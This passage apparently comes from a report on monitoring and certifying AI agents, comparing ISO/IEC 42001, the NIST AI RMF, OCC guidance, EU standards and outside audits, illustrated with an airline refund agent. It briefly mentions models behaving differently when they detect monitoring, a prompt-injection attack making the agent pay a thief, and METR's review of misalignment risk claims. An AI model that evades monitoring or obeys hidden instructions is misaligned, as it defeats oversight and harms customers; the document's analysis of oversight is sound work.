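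Both documents let the organisation choose what to monitor and how often. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests tracking how often a system succeeds at its tasks, but neither document has a required list of signals. Clause 9.1 lets the organisation decide when to measure, and Govern 1.5 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes "determining the frequency of periodic review" among the organisation's tasks. The crosswalk on NIST's site pairs Govern 1.5 with Clauses 8.2 to 8.4, which also let the organisation choose its intervals.

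Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a numerical threshold for returning a system to an earlier version. NIST's Measure 2.6 comes closest. It says safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures, but it doesn't specify how fast a response should be. *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's Playbook, explains that performance may shift after release, or drift, and that regular monitoring helps organisations detect this. It then lists four possible responses to the risks they find: avoid, accept, mitigate or transfer. If an airline notices its AI agent getting worse, formally accepting the risk is therefore one of the options NIST lists.

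The two documents also don't specify who monitors a model that a supplier owns. Control A.10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make sure responsibilities are allocated between itself, its suppliers and its customers, but doesn't prescribe the allocation. Under Govern 6.2 of the NIST framework, the organisation needs contingency processes for failures in third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk", and it decides which systems those are.

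### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what practitioners told NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about how they monitor deployed systems and what stops them from doing so.

The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one, with NIST's AI Consortium, drew 157 people. These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere counts more than 250 participants, and thanks about 200 experts from outside government. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from a set of 23 and following their citations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring:

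| Category | What it checks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | The share of refunds that are correct |
| Operational | The service is consistent across its infrastructure | How often the agent times out |
| Human factors | People find the system transparent and its output good | Whether passengers understand its explanations |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Attempts to trick it into paying |
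| Compliance | The system follows laws, standards and other rules | Whether refunds meet the law on passengers' rights |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people are good | Whether elderly passengers get less than they are due |

Operational and compliance monitoring got the least attention in both the workshops and the papers. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. It could also reflect who came to the workshops.

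They then sort the difficulties into gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions, though they acknowledge that the three overlap. For reliability, the most serious gap is the lack of baselines and thresholds. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but these require a record of how the system normally performs. Participants also lacked datasets with known correct answers to compare live output against. The correct answer may arrive late, be expensive to establish or never arrive, which makes drift hard to detect. Some declines show up only after months of tracking, and participants had no settled way to compare models in use.

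Other difficulties affect every category:

- **Methods.** Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring, and some didn't know whether anyone had assessed the tools on sale. Metrics that suit one use often don't suit another, so it is hard to build one monitor for everybody. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether.
- **Visibility.** A model's developer often can't see how customers use it, and customers can't see inside the model. Sharing logs would help, but they may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on.
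- **Pace.** Suppliers release new features before their customers have worked out how to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up as the number of users grows.
- **Incentives.** Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to report their own incidents.
- **Resources.** Monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that carry out long tasks, and qualified staff are hard to find.

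Some barriers are specific to one category. Operational teams struggle to assemble logs from many separate machines. Security teams have to consider that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. Many organisations don't check whether people are breaking their terms of service. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never appear in an incident report. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

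Participants raised basic questions that remain open, including who should monitor a system and who should repair the faults found. They asked whether the level of risk or the particular use should determine what to monitor, and whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or after certain events. They also asked how monitoring differs from auditing, which pre-release tests still work after release, and how much checking to automate.

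The report collects opinions without ranking the problems or testing any solution, and the workshops took place before most of today's agents existed. Still, more than two years after NIST called for monitoring in production in Measure 2.4, published in January 2023, practitioners were asking who should do it, what they should look at and how often. This suggests that the subcategory gives them little guidance.

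ISO/IEC 42001 hasn't closed the gap either. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that no widely adopted standard fully addresses drift when an organisation retrains a model or moves to new technology. The page is not a strong source, since it confuses the European committee JTC 21 with the international one, SC 42, but its statement about drift agrees with what NIST heard.

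### An error budget for wrong refunds

Site reliability engineering, which Google's engineers developed for running large online services, has a practical method for setting thresholds. A team picks a *service-level indicator*, which is a measured share of good results, such as correct refunds out of all refunds. It then sets a *service-level objective*, a target for that indicator over a fixed period. The failures that the target still allows are the *error budget*:

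error budget = (1 − objective) × number of requests

While budget remains, the team can release changes freely. When it runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service recovers. The team agrees on this rule in advance so that nobody has to argue during a crisis about whether the problems are serious enough to stop feature releases.

The airline allows 100 wrong refunds a day out of 10,000, so its objective is 99% correct. Over 30 days the agent handles 300,000 requests, which gives a budget of 3,000 wrong refunds. If the agent normally gets 50 a day wrong, it would use 1,500 in a month, or half the budget.

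Suppose something changes after ten days and the agent starts getting 250 a day wrong. It has used 500 of its budget by then, and the remaining 2,500 will last ten more days. The *burn rate* is how fast the budget is being used, divided by the rate that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. Here it rises from 0.5 to 2.5. An alert on the burn rate can go off long before the budget is gone.

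Ordinary uptime monitoring would miss the change. A typical uptime objective is that 99.9% of requests get a valid response within 30 seconds, which allows 300 failures in 300,000 requests. The monitoring software checks that a response arrived, in the right format and on time. A refund of €40 to a passenger who was due €400 passes all three checks, so the agent could pay 250 passengers a day the wrong amount without the airline's dashboard recording a failure.

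The airline can measure correctness only if somebody knows the right answer. Clerks can't recheck 10,000 refunds a day, but they could recheck a random 200. At the normal error rate they would find one wrong refund a day on average, and after the change they would find five. If the airline sets its alarm to go off at four or more wrong refunds in a day's sample, it will get a false alarm about once every 54 days. It has a 74% chance of noticing the change on the first day and a 93% chance by the end of the second. By then the agent will have made about 500 wrong refunds since the change, compared with 2,500 if the airline waits for the budget to run out.

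The clerks aren't a perfect reference. Working alone, they got 150 refunds in 10,000 wrong, so about three disagreements in a daily sample of 200 would be the clerk's mistake. A second clerk should therefore settle each disagreement before it counts. Passengers' complaints can't replace the sample, because someone who gets too much money has no reason to write in. A participant in NIST's workshops similarly said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

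The sample also gives only an estimate of the remaining budget. If clerks find 30 errors in a month's 6,000 checks, the best guess is 1,500 wrong refunds in total, but the true figure could easily be from 1,000 to 2,100.

Error budgets have two further weaknesses when a team applies them to agents. They count all failures equally, but the airline tolerates only one misdirected payment above €5,000 every ten days, or three a month. At that rate, a 2% sample would find one about every 17 months, so clerks need to check every large payment. The method also comes from services where a failed request often does little harm because the user can reload the page. A wrong refund stays wrong until someone corrects it, so the airline must still repay the passengers it has shortchanged, even if it stays within the budget.

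### A supplier's silent model update

Suppose the change on day ten was an unannounced update in which the supplier replaced the model behind the agent with a newer version under the same name. The new model is better at most things, but it misreads one of the airline's fare rules.

Both documents would have had the airline prepare, before the update, for problems with its supplier. Clause 8.1 covers outside products, and under Map 4.2 the airline identifies and documents its internal controls for third-party components. An airline that took these seriously might have negotiated a contract that fixed the model version or guaranteed 30 days' notice of changes. But neither document requires those terms, and a small customer may not be able to get them. The supplier has no duties under either document unless it follows that document itself.

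The airline does nothing on the night of the update, because its change-control procedures start when someone proposes a change and nobody there has proposed one. Clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", covers changes to the management system, not to the AI system.

The airline can therefore find out only through monitoring. Measure 2.4 covers the system "and its components", which includes the supplier's model if the airline listed it as one. Manage 3.2 calls more specifically for monitoring pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. In the Playbook, NIST also suggests comparing a system's performance before and after deployment. A.6.2.6 requires documented performance monitoring, but if the airline had defined performance as response time, it could comply fully and notice nothing. A yearly audit would probably come too late to help.

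A fixed set of test requests would find the problem sooner than clerks can. The airline could run the same 300 old requests every night and compare the agent's answers with the known correct ones. The agent would normally get the same one or two wrong. If it got seven or eight wrong one night, and nobody at the airline had changed anything, staff would have good reason to ask the supplier what it had changed. The test would catch the problem only if some of the 300 requests involved the fare rule in question.

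Once the airline knows about the update, Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to review the consequences and mitigate any harm as necessary, because the update was an unintended change from the airline's point of view. If the change is significant, Clause 8.2 also requires a new risk assessment. A rise from 50 wrong refunds a day to 250 is surely significant, but if the figure had risen only to 70, the airline could reasonably have decided otherwise. Under the AI RMF, the update doesn't automatically trigger any equivalent step. But the airline's evidence for Measure 2.5 concerns the old model, so it would have to repeat the test to make the same claim about the new one.

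The airline now has to limit the damage. Going back to the old version would be best, if the supplier still offers it. If not, Manage 2.4 calls for a way to disengage or deactivate the system, with someone responsible for doing so. If a clerk can process 100 refunds a day, replacing the refund agent takes 100 clerks, and an airline that dismissed its clerks when it introduced the agent won't have enough staff to switch it off completely. It would do better to send only the refunds under the misread fare rule to its remaining clerks and let the agent handle the rest. A freeze on releases, the usual remedy in site reliability engineering, wouldn't help because the supplier controls the releases.

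Next, the airline informs passengers. Under A.8.4 it follows its own plan for communicating incidents to users, which might cover only those who complain. Manage 4.3 covers everyone affected, so to follow it the airline would search its records for every refund the new model got wrong. It can do that only if its event logs show which refunds came after the update, and A.6.2.8 largely lets the organisation decide what to log.

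Finally, the airline should turn the failure into a test, for example by adding 20 requests involving the misread fare rule to its nightly set, so that it would notice the same mistake after any later update. It should keep these requests out of the random sample it uses to estimate the overall error rate, because otherwise the estimate would no longer describe ordinary traffic. Clause 10.2 also requires the airline to consider the cause of a nonconformity. The model misread a fare rule, but the airline also had no way of knowing when the model changed, which will lead to another incident if the airline doesn't fix it.

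### New guidance for banks and on incidents

Banks can draw on a more detailed framework, which the OCC issued for examiners on 4 November 2026. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the OCC has separate principles for simpler models.

The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. It also provides what it calls an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.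 By the same reasoning, an airline would monitor an agent that issues refunds more closely than a much more advanced one that writes holiday brochures.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components on operation:

- For performance monitoring, a bank may match its metrics, thresholds and escalation to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.
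- For resilience, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure, and how it would suspend the system, if the system is consequential or autonomous.
- The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.
- After a material change, a bank may reassess the risk and update its record of what the system may do. The framework also recognises that a bank may depend on models that a supplier updates continuously.

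This guidance answers some of the questions raised in NIST's workshops. It says what should determine how closely and how often a bank monitors, and it separates averages from rare disasters, as the airline needs to do with its large payments. Testing the arrangements for suspending a system is also a good idea, since it would reveal the missing clerks before an incident did. But the OCC gives principles for setting thresholds and leaves the numbers to each bank, and a supplier can still change a model without notice.

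The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank's existing legal obligations still apply to whatever its agents do, and Morrison Foerster points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, so a bank that treats it as a fixed checklist will fall behind.

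On incidents, NIST Internal Report 8621 records the views of more than 400 participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop but sets no requirements. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the workshop's opening slides, proposed treating attacks on AI systems separately from misuse and malfunction. For example, it is an attack if a thief hides instructions in a message and the refund agent pays him, while the agent's misreading of the fare rule is a malfunction.

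Whether an incident is an attack or a malfunction affects who responds. A company's security team already has procedures for attacks, and NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incidents, to cover attacks on AI. That team might close the case of the misread fare rule within an hour because nobody broke in. Raunak and Cihon propose separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but they focus on harm to national security and public safety. Their guidance on malfunctions may therefore not cover wrong refunds, even in large numbers, although it would otherwise be the best fit.

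NIST lists other work it still has to do, including on monitoring, collecting evidence and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Until NIST finishes, if an airline wants its supplier to announce updates, keep old versions available or help investigate a failure, it has to put that in the contract.

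## What a certificate or a claim of alignment proves

AI suppliers advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and alignment with the AI RMF, and customers can easily take either as evidence that the product works. A certificate comes from an outside audit, while a supplier that claims alignment has usually assessed itself.

### How a certification audit works

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates. A supplier pays a certification body to audit it against the standard. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Some certification bodies operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether the one that issued the supplier's certificate is accredited.

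Accredited certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all kinds of management system. In July 2025, about 19 months after publishing ISO/IEC 42001, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for audits of AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Auditors therefore assessed the earliest certified organisations under the general rules alone. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management system certification as a new market in which auditors need specific competence criteria. An experienced factory auditor, for example, may not know that an AI agent can pass a test and fail the same test an hour later.

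Certification runs in a three-year cycle:

| Stage | What the certification body does | What it might examine for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, first stage | Reviews documents and decides whether the organisation is ready | The scope and the Statement of Applicability |
| Initial audit, second stage | Interviews staff and checks records to see whether they follow the documented processes | The test plan, the results and the release decision |
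| Decision | Has people who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify | The auditors' findings and the supplier's corrections |
| Surveillance, at least once a year | Re-examines part of the management system | Complaints, changes and earlier faults |
| Recertification, before the three years end | Examines the whole management system again | How it has worked over the three years |

The certification body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists procedures for both among the standard's contents.

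A certificate can cover only part of a company. A supplier might sell a refund agent and a fraud detector but have a certificate that covers only the team behind the fraud detector. Its website could still truthfully describe the company as certified, so a buyer has to read the scope on the certificate.

Auditors also examine only a sample of what is in scope. Suppose a supplier has 40 AI systems and released three without the test its own rules require. If the auditors pick five systems at random, they have about a 66% chance of missing all three. A sensible auditor would choose the riskiest systems instead, so an agent that pays out money is more likely to be examined than a tool that summarises meetings. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that sampling can't guarantee full conformity.

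Auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise as minor. One missing signature on a test plan would probably be minor, but a failure to test any of the 40 systems would surely be major. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the supplier has corrected any major nonconformities, but it may accept a plan to correct minor ones. A newly certified supplier can therefore still have known faults.

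### Self-declared alignment with the AI RMF

The AI RMF has no equivalent procedure, because NIST offers no certificate and accredits no auditors. A supplier that claims alignment may have achieved all 72 outcomes and kept evidence for each, or it may have adopted only the parts it liked, which NIST permits. A knowingly false claim could lead to legal action for deceptive advertising, but "aligned" is so vague that it would be hard to prove the claim false.

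A claim of alignment is more useful when it is specific. A supplier could list the subcategories it has addressed, the version of the agent, the date and the evidence. If its report under Measure 2.5 describes eight errors in 2,000 randomly chosen refund requests, a buyer can learn more about the agent from that report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the buyer has to trust the supplier or repeat the test, whereas a certificate means an outsider has at least looked at the supplier's files.

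### From "certified" to "reliable"

Suppose an airline is choosing a refund agent, and one supplier offers its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of reliability. To get from the certificate to a reliable agent, the airline needs six premises:

1. The certificate is valid and covers this agent.
2. The supplier follows its management system in practice.
3. That system requires the agent to reach a stated result in a sound test before release.
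4. The agent reached that result.
5. The result is good enough for the airline's use.
6. Neither the agent nor its conditions of use have changed in a way that matters since the test.

The airline can settle whether the certificate is valid and covers the agent in an afternoon, by reading it and contacting the certification body.

The audit gives fairly good evidence that the supplier follows its own processes, though auditors see only a sample and the supplier usually knows the date in advance. A year of meeting minutes, test records and corrected faults is hard to fake in the week before an audit, and interviews tend to reveal when staff have never used a process.

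A certificate is much weaker evidence that the supplier had to reach a particular test result. The supplier may have left out the controls on testing and deployment if its risk assessment didn't call for them. Even if it adopted the control on verification and validation, that control doesn't clearly require a pass mark. The airline can ask for the Statement of Applicability and the test plan, but the supplier doesn't have to show them to customers.

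If there was a pass mark, the auditors may have seen a report in which the agent reached it, but they don't normally rerun the test. They could notice that a test had used only 50 requests, or that the developers had marked their own work, and a good auditor would ask about both. They would probably miss an error in the answer key.

The audit gives the least support to the premise that the result is good enough for the airline. The supplier chose its pass mark, perhaps for customers whose clerks check every draft, and an agent that gets 95% of drafts right may suit them. If the airline lets the same agent pay out 1,000 refunds a day unchecked, about 50 of them will be wrong. The auditors didn't consider the airline's fare rules, passengers or tolerance for error, and had no reason to. Even the airline in the earlier example, with its 60% pass mark, could conform to the standard if its documents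 were in order.

The agent has also probably changed since its last audit. If its underlying model changes every three weeks, it will go through about 17 versions between annual audits. The last audit is some evidence that the supplier tests each version properly, but no auditor has seen the tests for the current one.

Small doubts add up over six premises. If the airline gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is only about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). For the premises about the pass mark and the airline's own use, 90% would be generous. If a premise is false, the agent may still be reliable, but the argument no longer gives the airline a reason to believe that it is.

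Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not present the certification of its management system as certification of its product. It may not put the management-system certification mark on a product, or use the mark in any way that could suggest the product conforms. It may state on packaging that its management system is certified, provided the statement doesn't imply that the product is certified too.

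### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

Defenders of certification can accept all this and still recommend it. A test result describes one version of an agent, but a buyer who signs a five-year contract will depend on dozens of versions that don't exist yet. How well those versions work will depend on whether the supplier tests them, notices complaints and fixes the causes, and an audit of the supplier's processes is relevant to all three. In the earlier example of a model update that made an agent misread a fare rule, a certified supplier ought to have somebody responsible for the problem, a record of what changed and a duty to deal with the consequences. Outside auditors return each year to check whether the supplier dealt with them.

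Certification also saves work. If a supplier has 50 customers and each sends its own auditors, the supplier has to answer much the same questions 50 times. One audit by a competent body can replace most of that work, and it gives some benefit to small customers who could never afford their own audit.

Critics mainly object that a certificate or a claim of alignment concerns the supplier's process. A company can follow its process faithfully and still produce a bad agent because its pass mark was too low or its test used the wrong requests. Certification may make things worse if a buyer sees the certificate and skips its own test. Critics also object that the supplier chooses and pays the certification body, and can switch to another if the auditors are too strict. Accreditation limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

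The disagreement is partly about what the certificate signals. A signal separates good suppliers from bad ones if it is harder for the bad ones to get. A supplier with chaotic records has to spend months putting them in order before an audit, so a certificate does help to identify orderly suppliers. But among suppliers with tidy records, one with an unreliable agent can get certified as easily as one with a reliable agent. The certificate therefore helps to identify reliable agents only to the extent that tidy suppliers tend to build better ones.

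Certified suppliers may well be more likely to have a reliable agent, but a certificate could still make little difference to a buyer's judgement. Suppose half of all suppliers have an agent that is good enough for the airline, and 60% of those suppliers hold a certificate, compared with 40% of the others. Learning that a supplier is certified then raises the chance that its agent is good enough from 50% to 60%. By contrast, an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong has only about a 0.2% chance of handling a test of 300 randomly chosen refund requests without an error (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). An airline that can run only one check on the agent it is about to install would do better to run this test than to check for a certificate.

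A certificate seems to be evidence of a supplier's future conduct, as its defenders argue, but poor evidence about a particular agent, as its critics argue. A buyer with a long contract needs evidence about both. Older management standards offer some data on how well a certificate predicts better results.

### Evidence from older management standards

The hard part of such research is accounting for selection, meaning which factories choose to apply. Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries per 100 workers a year, down from 7.5 before they applied, and other factories have 10. Certification can account for at most the fall from 7.5 to 6, which is 20%. The rest of the 40% gap between the two groups arises because careful factories were more likely to apply. A buyer may not mind, because the certificate still points to a safer factory. But selection should matter a great deal to a government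 considering compulsory certification, since compulsion would bring in the careless factories too.

In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) separated the two effects for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. They combined records from large certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others. After certification, their cases fell by about another 20% relative to comparable workplaces. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for management standards, because it measures the harm the standard is meant to prevent.

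*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, complied better with government regulations. This result includes a statistical adjustment for facilities choosing whether to seek certification. The adjustment depends on assumptions about why they do so, so the result is less convincing than one from an experiment.

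The evidence on ISO 9001, the quality standard, is less direct. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted it with similar companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The study matched companies on size, industry and other recorded features, but not on how good their managers were, and good managers could explain both the certificate and the growth. It also didn't measure how often the companies' products failed, which is the outcome closest to the reliability of an AI agent.

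These results make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 does some good, but there is reason to expect a weaker effect on reliability. US employers must record injuries under common definitions, so a factory's managers know when injuries are rising, and researchers can compare factories. There is no common count of wrong refunds, so a company that certifies its AI management system can choose what to count as a failure, or count nothing useful.

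Evidence of the same quality for ISO/IEC 42001 will take time. The standard isn't yet three years old, so no certificate has run for its full term. A convincing study would need failure rates for the same kind of AI system before and after certification, at both certified and uncertified companies. It would also need a definition of failure that the companies didn't choose. An insurer or a large buyer with many suppliers could collect such data. Until someone does, the 20% figure from OHSAS 18001 is a reason for mild optimism about management standards, but it shouldn't serve as an estimate for AI.

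### What the documents count for in European law

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. The system must cover, among other things, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and testing before, during and after development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a provider no legal presumption that it complies with Article 17, though the requirements sound similar and a certified company will have done some of the work.

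A standard creates a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act only if it is harmonised. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that suspects a breach can still investigate, but it has to overcome the presumption. A provider may instead show compliance another way, though this usually means more work and less certainty.

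*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the Act. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act also regulates products, so its standards have to cover the AI system as well as the organisation. The brief slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, because the standard does require an assessment of effects on people, but a provider could complete that assessment and still accept the risk to them. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Commission's AI Office had signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act didn't fully match.

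CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal. As of October it was the only harmonised standard for the Act. In November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how standards bodies write the other standards for the Act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

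CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from October 2025, is considerably stricter about testing than ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC may have changed details before publication, but these are the main differences for reliability:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as quality or success | Requirements that the organisation determines, including customers' expectations | Compliance with the AI Act's requirements |
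| Requirements for the system | Specified and documented, if the organisation adopts the control | Complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate, with accuracy and robustness among them |
| Acceptance of test results | "Criteria for their use", with acceptable error rates only in the guidance | Numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures |
| Repeatability of tests | Left to the organisation | Test plans that others can reproduce, with the conditions stated |
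| Versions | Left largely to the organisation | Each version traceable to its documents and to the businesses that received it |

The row on acceptance closes the biggest gap in ISO/IEC 42001, because the draft requires a test plan that a system can fail. The provider still picks the limit. The JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every kind of system, but it wants them to require providers to show that their chosen thresholds are appropriate, which is roughly what an assurance case does. The draft refers to another standard, prEN 18229-2, for more on testing accuracy, but that standard isn't yet harmonised. For now, a provider can get a presumption that its quality management system complies with Article 17, but no harmonised standard gives it a presumption that its AI system is accurate and robust enough for Article 15.

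The draft also has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified provider can see which documents it could reuse. These matches have the same limits as those in any other crosswalk.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. A refund agent isn't on the list, so Article 17 probably won't apply to it. If the airline's supplier also sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the supplier would have to meet Article 17 for that tool.

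Even then, an outside auditor may never see the tool, because the Act lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the listed uses. Under ISO/IEC 42001, outsiders check the organisation, but nobody has to judge the system. The Act does require that judgement, though the company that sells the system often makes it. Regulators can demand the documents afterwards and impose penalties, which gives the company a reason to be honest.

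### State laws in the US

Two American states have given companies that follow the documents some legal defence. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026, dealt with discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company could defend itself if it had found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework, such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, both of which the law named. Dhiman treats this as a sign of the framework's growing influence, but such influence can disappear quickly, since companies can no longer rely on the old law.

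The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It mainly bans developing or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation itself, for example through testing or other people's feedback. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, though a certified company could argue that the standard qualifies.

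Neither law treats the documents as proof that a system works. Both defences reward a company for looking for its own faults, which is sensible, but neither depends on a measured failure rate. An airline whose agent accidentally underpaid passengers would gain nothing from the Texas defence, because the ban on harmful intentions wouldn't cover the mistake. The passengers would sue under their contracts or consumer law, and the outcome would depend on whether they were paid the correct amount.

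### Audits of claims about systems

An auditor can also start from a claim about a system and check whether the evidence supports it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a review, published in May, of one section of the February risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The section covered the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR issued an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report in the ways described in the updated review. METR also published an account of how it did the review.

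METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means models acting on goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

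METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion about risk while rejecting much of the argument for it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have no natural way to reach that finding, but could confirm that Anthropic had a process for assessing risk, followed it and had the right person approve the result. The argument matters in practice because a conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities will expire when a more capable model arrives, while one that depends on good safeguards might last longer.

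Reviews like METR's take experts a long time, cover one claim at one date, and depend on the company's willingness to share evidence. The public version omits some of the examples behind METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, so readers have to take METR's word for them. The reviews concern catastrophes rather than everyday failures, but the method would also work for a refund agent. An airline could ask an outside engineer with access to the test requests, the answer key and the logs to challenge the supplier's claim that at most 1% of refunds are wrong.

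Outside audits of the largest AI developers may soon become more common. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that met the White House's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agreement under which each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by 31 December. The companies face no penalty for missing the date, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding.

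The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls that those auditors may have to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. If the auditors check only whether each company has the agreed controls, their reports will resemble ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If they examine evidence about the models, as METR does, their reports could support or undermine a claim about how a model behaves.

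Who chooses and pays the auditors will matter as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories in this group cut their pollution. Measuring smoke and waste water against a fixed legal limit is easier than judging an AI model, yet false reports were common until the researchers changed the incentives. Under the White House agreement, each company hires its own auditor.
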